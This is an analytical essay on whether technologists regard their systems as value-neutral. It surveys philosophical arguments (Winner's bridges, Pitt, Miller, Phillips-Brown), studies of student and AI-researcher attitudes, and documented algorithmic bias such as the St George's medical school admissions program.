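# Do technologists see their systems as value-neutral? Beliefs, documented bias and what practitioners can do

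## What it means to call a system neutral

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that a technology has no moral or political value in itself and that only its uses do. The usual example is a knife. If one person murders somebody with it and another uses it to peel an orange for somebody who is starving, the blame and praise belong entirely to the people, according to the thesis. The thesis is part of instrumentalism, the wider view that technologies are only means and should be judged only by the ends people use them for. The American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people is a popular version of this view. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks most people see technology in general the same way.

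Most philosophers of technology reject the idea that technology is value-neutral. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), says several schools share this view, and Heyndels, in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), found explicit defences of neutrality hard to find. In the technology business, though, people use the word "neutral" every day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way", while critics of the industry flatly reply that no algorithm is neutral. The dispute matters more for software than for simple tools such as knives, because software now scores borrowers, ranks job applicants and flags families for investigation.

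Much of it is at cross purposes. "Neutral" can mean at least four things:

- Embodiment: the artefact itself contains no values.
- Use: the artefact favours nobody until somebody uses it, and whatever good or harm follows comes from the user's choice.
- Data: the system's output is objective because it comes from data and not from anybody's opinion.
- Same rule: the system applies one rule to everyone.

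A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, a car insurer might charge young men more than young women because its records show that young men crash more often. The price is based on data, but the insurer applies a different rule to men and women. Another example, which Miller mentions, is an HP camera. In a widely watched 2009 video, it tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera presumably ran the same program on both faces, but it did not work equally well for both people.

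The embodiment and use claims are harder to tell apart, and the value-neutrality thesis usually combines them. Steps at a courthouse door show the difference. The architect may never have thought about wheelchairs, so the steps arguably express no value. But they keep some visitors out before anyone decides to use them well or badly.

### The bridges of Long Island

The best-known attack on the neutrality thesis is the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argued that artefacts can have political properties in two ways. First, an artefact's design can settle a dispute in a community by giving one side what it wants. Second, some technologies may require, or at least strongly suit, a particular arrangement of power.

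Winner's first example is the low overpasses that Robert Moses built across the parkways of Long Island. Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some of his roughly two hundred overpasses had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and concluded that Moses chose the height on purpose, so that people who depended on public transport, many of them poor or Black, would have trouble reaching Jones Beach, his showpiece park, while white car owners could still drive there.

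The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, re-examined the evidence and found it thin. Caro's account of the motive rests on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who inferred the motive decades later after measuring a bridge with a yardstick. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries anyway, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would also have cost much more. People without cars could still reach the Long Island beaches by rail and ordinary road, although Moses did veto a branch line to Jones Beach itself. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist", like nearly everyone in his class. In a reply to critics in the same issue, *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account,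 although his article calls the story "counterfactual".

*The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, by the city planning historian Thomas Campanella (2017), later compared measurements of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time. Moses's were clearly lower. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes heights of 2.73 metres for his parkway and 3.08 and 3.13 metres for two comparable roads. Campanella sided with Caro, but not everyone agrees, and Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) still treats the anecdote as open to debate.

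The measurements support the idea that Moses departed from the usual practice. They are weaker evidence that this kept anyone out, since a twelve-foot bus (about 3.66 metres) is taller than the figure for the other two roads as well. The general ban on buses is also weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. Caro has recalled Shapiro telling him that legislation can always change, whereas a bridge is very hard to tear down. If that was Moses's reasoning, he built low to make the ban permanent, and the ban and the bridges were parts of one plan. But this again rests on Shapiro's word, and Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive.

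The bridges are weak evidence, but Winner's argument doesn't depend on them. His tomato harvester is a better case. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in one pass and saves growers five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. No one planned this, and Winner reports that two people who studied the controversy expressly cleared the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. He makes a similar point about the buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled Americans out of public life, which he blames on long neglect rather than anyone's intention.

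This is a very strong argument against the use claim. A farmer who drives the harvester exactly as its makers intended still produces the result, and the machine's size and price had already limited which farmers could take part. The argument is weaker against the embodiment claim. A defender of neutrality can accept every figure and still say that the values belonged to the university that paid for the research and to the market that rewarded it, and that the machine only had consequences.

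Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies require a particular political order. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which he thinks demands a rigid chain of command under any regime. He is more cautious about railways and factories, which he says suit hierarchy, and he leaves open whether they require it. Software is usually more flexible than any of these. Its makers could nearly always have built it differently, so most software belongs with the bridges and the harvester, where somebody chose one design out of several.

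### Pitt's challenge and Miller's reply

The fullest defence of the embodiment claim comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*. Miller reconstructs it as a short argument:

1. An artefact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if we can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. We cannot do that.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

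The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Pitt supports by asking his readers to look at a blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses. "Please point to the place where we see the value," he writes. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks one number as a prejudice and the other as engineering. Pitt also argues that people disagree about what an object stands for. His example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, which may mean prestige to the university's president and a route into professional sport to the players, so it is unclear whose value the stadium would contain.

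Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements, because all human decisions involve them. Choosing a cheaper way to cast a ceiling, for example, reflects somebody's view of cost against safety. (This report returns to the underlying philosophical argument, that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement, when it discusses the choice of errors.) But he argues that calling technology "value-laden" in this sense means only that people made it. He also distrusts the motive for denying neutrality, since people who blame the machine avoid responsibility themselves.

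Miller attacks the first premise by arguing that a value can be present in an object even if nobody can detect it. Values built into objects are often effective because nobody notices them. A law closing a beach to Black visitors would have provoked a fight, but a low bridge that keeps them away looks like any other bridge. City benches with high armrests between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, yet most passers-by see only a bench. Pitt can insist that values be visible because he defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action, and people must be able to recognise an endorsement that motivates them. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which doesn't rule out values in objects from the start. I think Miller wins this exchange comfortably, or at least shows that Pitt's argument depends heavily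 on his definition.

The two sides are more evenly matched on the second premise. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a function laden with that value, performing the function effectively requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The armrests pass, but the bridges may not, because Joerges gave several other justifications for their height. Miller says he is assuming Winner's history for the sake of argument. He means the test only as a sufficient condition, so the bridges could embody racism without passing it. Still, very little software will pass, because almost any design decision can be defended on grounds of accuracy or cost.

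Pitt's broader method, asking what reasons could explain a feature and then checking, holds up better. Winner, Joerges and Campanella all did this, and they argued about evidence. Pitt's blueprint test would also rule out purposes along with prejudices. A drawing of a bridge displays neither, so the test would wrongly imply that the bridge has no purpose.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. An ordinary decision can lapse with the person who made it, but the designers of the New York subway left out disabled passengers, and correcting that now would mean digging much of it up. Old software can be nearly as hard to change. In 2016, control of the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks. Miller's reply is weaker for a credit model that a bank retrains every few months, but it still partly applies, because the bank's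 definition of a bad borrower can pass from one version to the next without anyone reconsidering it.

Miller points out that people can also evade responsibility by claiming neutrality, as arms dealers do when they say they merely supply neutral tools. He thinks engineers who believe in neutrality will leave moral questions to the users of their products. Researchers have run several surveys to find out whether working engineers do believe in it.

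### Algorithms and their aims

The bridge and harvester examples help little with the data and same-rule claims. Milo Phillips-Brown's *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) is more useful for these. It defines neutrality relative to a system's aim. A system is neutral only if values external to that aim play no role in how it delivers its results. A search engine aims at relevance, so neither its owner's profits nor anyone's politics should affect the ranking.

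External values can override a system's aim or supplement it. They overrode it when Google ranked its own shopping service above more relevant competitors, for which the European Union fined it €2.42 billion. A company can avoid doing that, but Phillips-Brown argues that it cannot avoid supplementing the aim where the aim does not settle what the system should do. Suppose a curious child searches for "hurricane". One page is long and explains how hurricanes form, with a section on an obscure storm called Hortense. Another is short and covers the well-known Katrina. The long page is more informative and the short one more salient. The idea of relevance does not determine how much each quality should count, so whoever sets the weights must draw on something else.

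Choosing at random does not make a system neutral. Suppose a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. Giving each candidate an equal chance favours the Republican party, which gets the interview two times in three. Giving each party an equal chance favours the individual Democrats, who each have a one-in-four chance, compared with one in eight for each Republican.

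The same problem arises in systems with far more at stake. Phillips-Brown imagines one that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse if they return to their families. The aim of sorting children into low, medium and high risk does not determine whether "high risk" begins at 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The data claim fails because complete and accurate records could establish how likely abuse is, but not what likelihood is too high. Where to draw that line is a value-laden choice, a design decision that technical facts alone cannot settle because it favours some interests or goods over others.

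Many systems do satisfy the same-rule claim. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 US Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Clarence Thomas asked whether an algorithm that works the same way for pilaf recipes and Islamic State videos is neutral. In one sense it plainly is. But Phillips-Brown describes a search engine that gives the same heavy weight to salience for every page, which pushes a little-known political party down the rankings and keeps it little known. The search engine's operators have no political motive, and he accepts that this limited kind of neutrality is real. The party still has a fair complaint, because another weighting would have served relevance just as well.

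The argument assumes that competing qualities often have no single correct weighting, which some philosophers dispute. It also takes the system's aim as given, and Phillips-Brown notes that the aim may itself favour some groups over others, so a system could faithfully serve a bad aim. He concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a search engine that refuses to return child pornography departs from relevance and is better for it. The question worth debating is which values enter a system and how they may affect its results.

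In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert (2024) respond to Pitt. They think he takes the claim that technology can embody values too literally, since nobody supposes that justice is a physical part of a device. In their view, a sensible opponent of neutrality claims only that a device's design gives good reason to expect results in line with some value. They add that Pitt ties values to making decisions, which artificial agents (programs that pursue a goal with little human supervision) can do, unlike bridges. They cite experiments in text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

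The first point is right and useful, but the second is less secure. Pitt defined a value as an endorsement by a person or a group, so he could say that a program that ranks options by a reward its designers wrote endorses nothing, and that the values remain the designers'. This objection hardly matters on Swoboda and Lauwaert's looser reading. If adding a component to a system makes it predictably more honest or less harmful, the system's design was not neutral in any sense that affects the people who deal with it.

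### Bias in computer systems

If complete neutrality is so rare, calling a system biased has to mean more than that it isn't neutral. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. A program that loses applications at random treats people badly but not systematically, so it isn't biased in this sense. Nor is a program that consistently turns down unqualified applicants, because it is systematic but not unfair. "Algorithmic bias" now usually refers to this kind of systematic and unfair disadvantage.

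They sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters the system through the people, practices or records behind it. For example, a loan program might mark applicants down for living in a poor district because lenders always have. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn a human matter into something a computer can process. If a travel agent's screen has room for only a few flights and the program lists airlines alphabetically, airlines at the end of the alphabet lose bookings even though nobody was prejudiced against them.

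Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use, often because society has changed since it was designed. The American scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals began in the early 1950s, when very few applicants were married to each other. It placed each doctor separately, and as more women entered medicine, this came to disadvantage couples who needed jobs in the same city. An inspection when the scheme began would not have shown many couples losing out.

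Statisticians use the same word for something else. In statistics, bias is the difference between what a method estimates on average and the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams heavy is biased in this sense and wrongs nobody. The reverse case causes more confusion. Suppose that police stop one group far more often than another for the same behaviour, and a model predicts future arrests with no average error for either group. Statistically it is an unbiased predictor of arrests. If a court then reads its output as a prediction of crime, members of the heavily policed group will look more dangerous than they are. An engineer who calls that model unbiased and a defendant who calls it biased can both be telling the truth.

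### The steps in building a predictive system

Most documented cases of algorithmic bias involve systems that predict something about a person, and nearly all such systems are built the same way. Suppose a lender wants help deciding who gets a loan. Its staff gather past cases, perhaps 100,000 old loans with a record of how each turned out. They choose a target variable, the quantity the system will learn to predict, such as whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. They also choose the inputs, the facts about each applicant that the system may use, such as income, debts and time in the current job. Some inputs can act as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for others, as a postcode can for race.

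A learning algorithm then searches for the combination of inputs that best reproduces the recorded outcomes. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, such as a 12 per cent chance of falling behind. The lender sets a threshold for acting on the score, and might refuse everyone over 15 per cent. A loan officer may treat the score as one consideration among several or follow it without much thought, or the software may send out refusals that nobody reviews. The search is the only step that runs without a person making decisions along the way, and even there somebody has told the program what counts as a good fit.

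## What technologists say about neutrality

People who build predictive systems make value-laden choices at nearly every step, but they may still believe that the finished product is neutral. Few researchers have asked them directly whether they do. Most have asked about ethics, responsibility or worries and inferred views on neutrality from the answers. The most direct evidence comes from a single class of 37 students.

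### Rogaway's class

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway taught a course on ethics and technology to computer science students at the University of California, Davis, from 2004 to 2024. In early 2013, he asked one class at the start and end of the term how far they agreed with the same 25 statements. The four possible answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. *Basic Attitudes Towards Technology and Ethics* (Rogaway, 2013) gives the totals for the 37 students who completed both questionnaires.

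The third statement was that "Technology itself is value-neutral" and that "it is what humans do with technology that is right/wrong". The number of students who agreed fell from 34 at the start (23 of them strongly) to 28 at the end (19 of them strongly). The table compares this with four other statements, in shortened form. The totals vary because some students skipped questions.

| Statement | Agreed at start | Agreed at end |
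|---|---|---|
| Technology itself is value-neutral | 34 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
| An engineer's work is inherently political | 10 of 35 | 18 of 36 |
| Nobody can accurately predict a technology's uses, so there is little sense in trying | 6 of 37 | 8 of 37 |
| Working at a US nuclear weapons laboratory is morally acceptable | 25 of 35 | 11 of 37 |
| An employer's effect on society will be a key consideration for me | 30 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

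The neutrality statement combines the embodiment claim with the use claim, so a student could not agree with the use claim while rejecting the other. Some of the 34 may have meant only to say that people alone can do wrong, which would lead them to agree with the use claim.

The students' other answers suggest that belief in neutrality didn't stop them thinking about consequences. Most thought it worth trying to predict how people will use a technology, and most said they would consider an employer's effect on society. Their answers to the weapons question are stronger evidence. At the end of the term, 28 of the 37 students called technology neutral and 26 thought it wrong to work at the laboratory, so at least 17 held both views. Those 17 didn't take "value-neutral" to mean that an engineer can build anything with a clear conscience.

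The fall from 34 to 28 is harder to interpret, because six students may have changed their minds, or ten may have moved one way and four the other. The teacher had also chosen his readings to challenge the idea, so some students may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. He described the responses in general as "disappointing".

In December 2025 he gave a talk in Trondheim about his two decades of teaching the course. Rogaway (2025), in *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, said he felt that his students had been "lied to, indoctrinated" with what he calls the Standard Technological Narrative. It consists of six claims:

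1. Technology is just a tool, with no politics and no ethical leaning.
2. Technology has made life great and is making it better.
3. Better technology will repair the damage that worse technology did.
4. We will overcome our climate and environmental problems.
5. Brilliant individuals drive technology and the market advances it.
6. We are on our way to a technological utopia.

He complains that the narrative is "just a story". He taught about 700 students, so his impression deserves some weight, but it is still a teacher's judgement, and he openly wants to change the views he describes. It is also possible to accept some of the six claims and reject others. For example, someone can consistently think that technology is neutral and that people will use it to ruin the planet.

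### Other students

*Teaching Students How to Frame Human-Computer Interactions* describes an exercise at Weber State University in Utah that separates belief in neutrality from optimism. The teacher draws a line on the board from instrumentalism, the view that technology is neutral, to technological determinism, the view that technology partly escapes human control and has ends of its own. A second line runs from utopia to dystopia. Each student chooses a position and defends it. Most of the 73 recorded students, many of them aspiring engineers, were optimists, and a little over half of the optimists leaned towards instrumentalism. Instrumentalist pessimists were the smallest group.

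That is much less agreement than Rogaway found, but the question was different. The students had to choose between technology as an obedient tool and technology with a will of its own. Neither option clearly fit a student who thought, like Winner, that a design can favour some people over others. So we can't tell from the exercise how many students would have rejected the value-neutrality thesis if asked about it directly.

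Rogaway's class is also getting old as evidence. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues point out in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that universities now often build ethics lessons into ordinary computing courses. Students have also grown up with news stories about biased algorithms. In *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 117 computing students at a large American public university in the autumn of 2024. Nearly 90 per cent said they could explain to a newcomer how AI can make biased or harmful decisions. They were divided on whether most developers of AI tools design them with ethics in mind, with 40 per cent agreeing and 36 per cent disagreeing.

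In follow-up interviews with 13 of the students, six called AI a "tool". This doesn't show that they were instrumentalists, because they were mostly talking about saving time on coursework, and people can call something a tool without holding any theory of its moral status. The students had signed up through courses on AI, machine learning or computing ethics, so they had probably heard more about bias than their classmates. Students who are confident that they can explain bias may still be unable to spot it in their own work.

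The sociologist Erin Cech followed American engineering students through their degrees and found that their concern for public welfare declined. She blames a culture of disengagement in engineering. Part of that culture is what she calls depoliticisation, the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work. This belief is close to the neutrality thesis, but it concerns engineers' work rather than what they make.

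Computing students may feel less social responsibility than other students. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 computing students with the rest of a sample of 982 at the Georgia Institute of Technology, all at or near graduation. On questions about whether their professional skills oblige them to help others, the computing students averaged 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.28 for the whole sample. They also scored lower on awareness of social needs, at 5.61 against 5.84.

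The gaps are real but modest, and the computing students still scored well above the middle of the scale. Only 8.9 per cent of invited students gave usable answers. Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student once, so they can't tell whether computing courses weaken a sense of responsibility or attract people who start with less of it. These results also don't measure belief in neutrality. Students may care a great deal or not at all about how people use technology, whether they think it is neutral or political.

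### Professionals and their share of the blame

Working engineers have a reputation for instrumentalism that the engineering scholar Byron Newberry thinks is mostly undeserved. In *Are engineers instrumentalists?* (2007), he argues that they are "proximate instrumentalists", who come to treat the technologies they know best as mere instruments without necessarily holding a general instrumentalist philosophy. For example, a database engineer might worry about what smartphones do to children but see only a storage problem in the database she maintains for an immigration office.

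This is an argument in an essay, not a survey result, but it is plausible. Anyone who works on something every day pays attention to whether it runs. One student whom Weichert and colleagues interviewed described something similar as a user. He said that in daily use "it's not easy to see the ethical issues", even though he knew they were there. If Newberry is right, the usual survey question is the wrong one, because it asks about technology in general, where engineers may be no more instrumentalist than anyone else. A better survey would ask each engineer about technology in general and then about the system they work on. Rogaway's questionnaire can't test the idea, because his students were not yet experts in anything in particular.

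Interviews reveal more about people's own work. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. The participants' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked them how fairness and ethics entered into their designs, and deliberately left "ethics" undefined.

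The practitioners saw responsibility as widely shared and accepted a limited part of it themselves. They described themselves as mediators between powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, users who do what they like with the product, and AI systems that keep changing after they are built. Widder and Nafus, in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, heard similar views from 27 AI engineers. Developers now assemble systems from ready-made modules that many people work on, and the engineers often thought that they lacked the power to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines or that answering them was not their job.

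Most of this conflicts with the neutrality thesis, though it can sound similar. A developer who says that the client chose the target variable is admitting that somebody made the choice and that it matters. The developer is complaining about a lack of power, and may well be right, since a junior programmer often can't overrule the customer. Only the part about users resembles the use claim. The part about systems developing beyond their makers' control is closer to determinism.

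Fairness can go unaddressed even when nobody believes the system is neutral, because the client may think the developers are handling it while the developers think it is the client's responsibility.

### Three defences of a deepfake tool

The best evidence of how developers argue for neutrality comes from an open-source project, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The project makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 men involved in the project, including programmers, moderators and users. They chose it because it was an extreme case and because its leaders had publicly taken a stand on ethics. The leaders refuse to help anyone make pornography and ban people who ask.

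Some interviewees defended the project as neutral. One compared it to paint and canvas, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Several mentioned Photoshop, which people have long used to put one person's face on another's body. The project's public statement says that people can use the software for good or ill, as they can any technology.

Many also argued that the technology was inevitable and that people would use something else if the project closed. An anonymous Reddit user had released the original face-swapping code, it had spread widely, and rival programs did the same job. One leader made this argument about a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software.

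Others appealed to freedom of use. The project's licence lets anyone run the code for any purpose, a right the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". The project's leaders said the licence left them unable to restrict anybody, although they had chosen it themselves.

People often conflate these arguments, but only the comparison with paint is a claim that the technology is neutral. Saying that deepfakes were coming anyway doesn't imply that they are harmless, since someone could say the same about nerve gas. It is a claim about how much difference one's own work makes, which evidence about rival programs could support or undermine. The argument for freedom of use is openly moral, because it ranks the user's liberty above the protection of the people whose faces appear in the videos. Miller defines a value as a basis for ranking, and by that definition a licence that guarantees this freedom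 embodies a value more plainly than almost any software does.

The interviewees were also less committed to neutrality than their slogans suggest. One said that most people who want to make abusive pornography just want the result and don't care how the software works. He thought built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though a very good programmer could remove the restrictions. Another noted that some deepfake apps that run on a company's own servers already filter nude pictures. Both were saying that design affects use, which contradicts the paint comparison.

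The leaders had considered a filter for pornographic images and a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against both because anyone could remove them from open code, and because users might move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. This decision may have been reasonable, but it depended on what different designs would lead to, which someone who really thought the design was neutral would have had no need to consider.

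Their efforts to discourage misuse had limits too. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software to make pornography. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him improve the program and he couldn't stop those users anyway. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 96 per cent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, so this use was common.

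Interviews with eleven men from one unusual project can't show how common any of these views is. They are more useful as a warning that the same survey answer can reflect different beliefs. A believer in inevitability and a believer in Freedom 0 might both tick "agree" when asked whether technology is value-neutral, and showing them that design affects use would change neither one's mind.

### What research papers leave out

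Another approach is to read what researchers publish. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and recorded which values the papers appealed to. The papers mostly presented their work as valuable because it performed well, generalised to new data or ran efficiently. They seldom connected it to a social need, and they discussed possible harm even less often.

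This is good evidence about what the field rewards. Accuracy and efficiency are values, and a researcher who always puts them first has ranked them above other things. It is much weaker evidence about what the authors believe. A paper on the strength of concrete rarely mentions the people who will live in the building, but that doesn't show that its authors think housing is unrelated to human welfare. Authors write for reviewers, within page limits, in a form they learned from earlier papers. They might leave out social effects because they deny them, because they take them for granted, or because they think speculating about them would look unprofessional. If a conference began to require a paragraph on social effects, authors would add one, but their beliefs might not change. Looking at highly cited papers is a further difficulty, because the selection partly reflects the tastes of the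 people who cite them.

Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), concedes that people rarely argue in print that machine learning is neutral. It reports that researchers more often express related ideas, such as that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects are outside their expertise, or that critics are really complaining about other people who deploy AI with bad data. It adds that some dismiss statements about a paper's broader impact as a "bureaucratic constraint".

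Like the neutrality thesis, each of these ideas gives researchers a reason to leave the subject alone. But they differ from that thesis, and some are partly true. Long-term effects are hard to predict, and a specialist in optimisation may know very little about housing policy. A researcher who says so might welcome help from a colleague who knows more, whereas a convinced believer in neutrality would see no need for it.

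### The survey of 4,260 AI researchers

The largest body of evidence comes from University College London. In the summer of 2024, a team there emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes their answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

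Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9 per cent. Bias came eighth, at 4.5 per cent, and was mentioned by 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men. Nearly a quarter of the answers referred to malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues read these answers as reflecting a familiar view that technology and its creators are neutral and that problems start with users. One respondent who had no worries wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

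The figures are weaker evidence of a belief in neutrality than they look. Respondents were asked for one worry, so the 4.5 per cent who named bias are only those who put it first. Someone who thinks bias is a grave problem may still be more frightened of fraud. Fear of misuse also does not imply a belief that the technology is neutral, since a person can believe that a landmine is designed to maim and still worry most about who lays it. Many other answers concerned AI itself or the people behind it, such as systems that nobody can explain (3.8 per cent), the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9 per cent) and development for profit (3.2 per cent).

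In answer to another question, two thirds of the researchers agreed that "The people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world effects. This counts against the use claim, because anyone who thought that only users were to blame should have disagreed. The result is compatible with the embodiment claim, since a person can hold a manufacturer responsible without thinking that the product contains values. O'Donovan and colleagues say the result surprised them, and conclude that researchers "do not see AI technologies as morally neutral". They also find some support for a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how it is used.

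That conclusion is an inference from several questions, because O'Donovan and colleagues report no question that asked the researchers directly whether AI is neutral. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers want AI to reflect human values. It also found a sense that technological change is inevitable, which is the argument many of the deepfake developers used. Wanting AI to reflect human values is in tension with believing that it cannot contain any, though someone who believes AI is neutral could take the phrase to mean only that people should use AI well.

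The sample is large but far from representative. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, equal to about 4 per cent of the people they emailed. They acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are probably more interested in the subject than their peers. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey reflects the views of researchers more than those of people who maintain systems such as a bank's credit model.

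*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) reports a survey that asked AI practitioners and two other groups to rate the importance of 12 values. The practitioners rated the values as less important on average than the other groups did. But they prioritized fairness more often than a sample chosen to match the US census, whose members put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. The survey suggests that practitioners care somewhat less about these values overall, but the fairness result doesn't fit the picture of engineers who think fairness has nothing to do with them.

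### The public, and the missing survey

Ordinary Americans have answered the neutrality question more directly than AI researchers have. In June 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as a "neutral" tool (*Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, 2025). In response, 38.7 per cent said no, it comes with a set of assumptions however people use it, while 35.4 per cent said yes, "It all depends on how it is used." The other 25.9 per cent were unsure. The margin of error is 3.8 points, so the poll can't show which side is larger.

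The gap between this result and Rogaway's 34 out of 37, or 92 per cent, is weak evidence that computing students think differently from the public. His students answered 12 years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and were judging technology in general. Verasight asked about one kind of product with well-known faults, and offered an "unsure" option, which a quarter of people chose. It also set out both positions, while Rogaway gave his students one statement to accept or reject, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. Nobody knows how either group would have answered the other's question.

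Researchers do not appear to have surveyed a representative sample of working engineers about whether technology is neutral. The nearest substitutes are studies of students, who may change their minds once they have a job, and of academic researchers, who may never have shipped a product. The interviews include practitioners, but only a few dozen, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics have probably thought about it more than most.

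On this evidence, the common claim that technologists believe in neutrality is only partly right. Many accept the slogan, at least as students, and some developers use it to defend a particular product. But when researchers ask professionals about their own work, the professionals talk much more about limited power and divided responsibility than about neutral tools. Many technologists also say that AI can be biased, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that only its uses matter.

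A better survey would ask about a specific design decision instead of the slogan that technology is value-neutral. It could tell credit modellers that a lender refuses loans above a 15 per cent risk threshold, and ask whether the data alone could show that 15 is the right number. Anyone who says yes holds the belief that worries the industry's critics. If respondents say no but also agree that technology is value-neutral, they probably mean only that people are to blame for their own actions.

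## Whether belief in neutrality makes systems more biased

Many technologists accept the slogan that technology is neutral, but that doesn't show that the belief makes their systems more biased. One of the oldest documented cases of algorithmic bias shows how hard the connection is to prove. The program's author wanted to make a selection process fairer, and faith in computers was only one of several reasons his colleagues left the program alone.

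### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and helped assess its applications. The school received about 2,500 a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, and the assessors rejected three quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70 per cent of the applicants who were interviewed received an offer, so the written stage was harder to pass.

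Franglen wrote a program to screen applicants. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules to imitate those choices, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. Unlike most predictive systems today, the program did not learn from records by itself. In 1979 both the program and human assessors graded the school's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program was screening every application.

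The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. It added 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, and higher scores were worse. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes a test he ran in November 1986 in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). He asked William Evans, an administrator who was using the program, to enter one applicant as a white man and then, changing nothing else, as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which would have earned an interview, to 37, which would not. The 18-point increase equals the sum of the two penalties.

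Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988) records that the commission published its findings on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, say that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives 60 as the upper figure for non-white candidates in one year, so multiplying it by the number of years the program ran would be risky. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

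Franglen had expected the program to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors, so that every applicant would face the same evaluation. The program did apply the same rules to every applicant, but one of those rules penalized applicants with foreign names.

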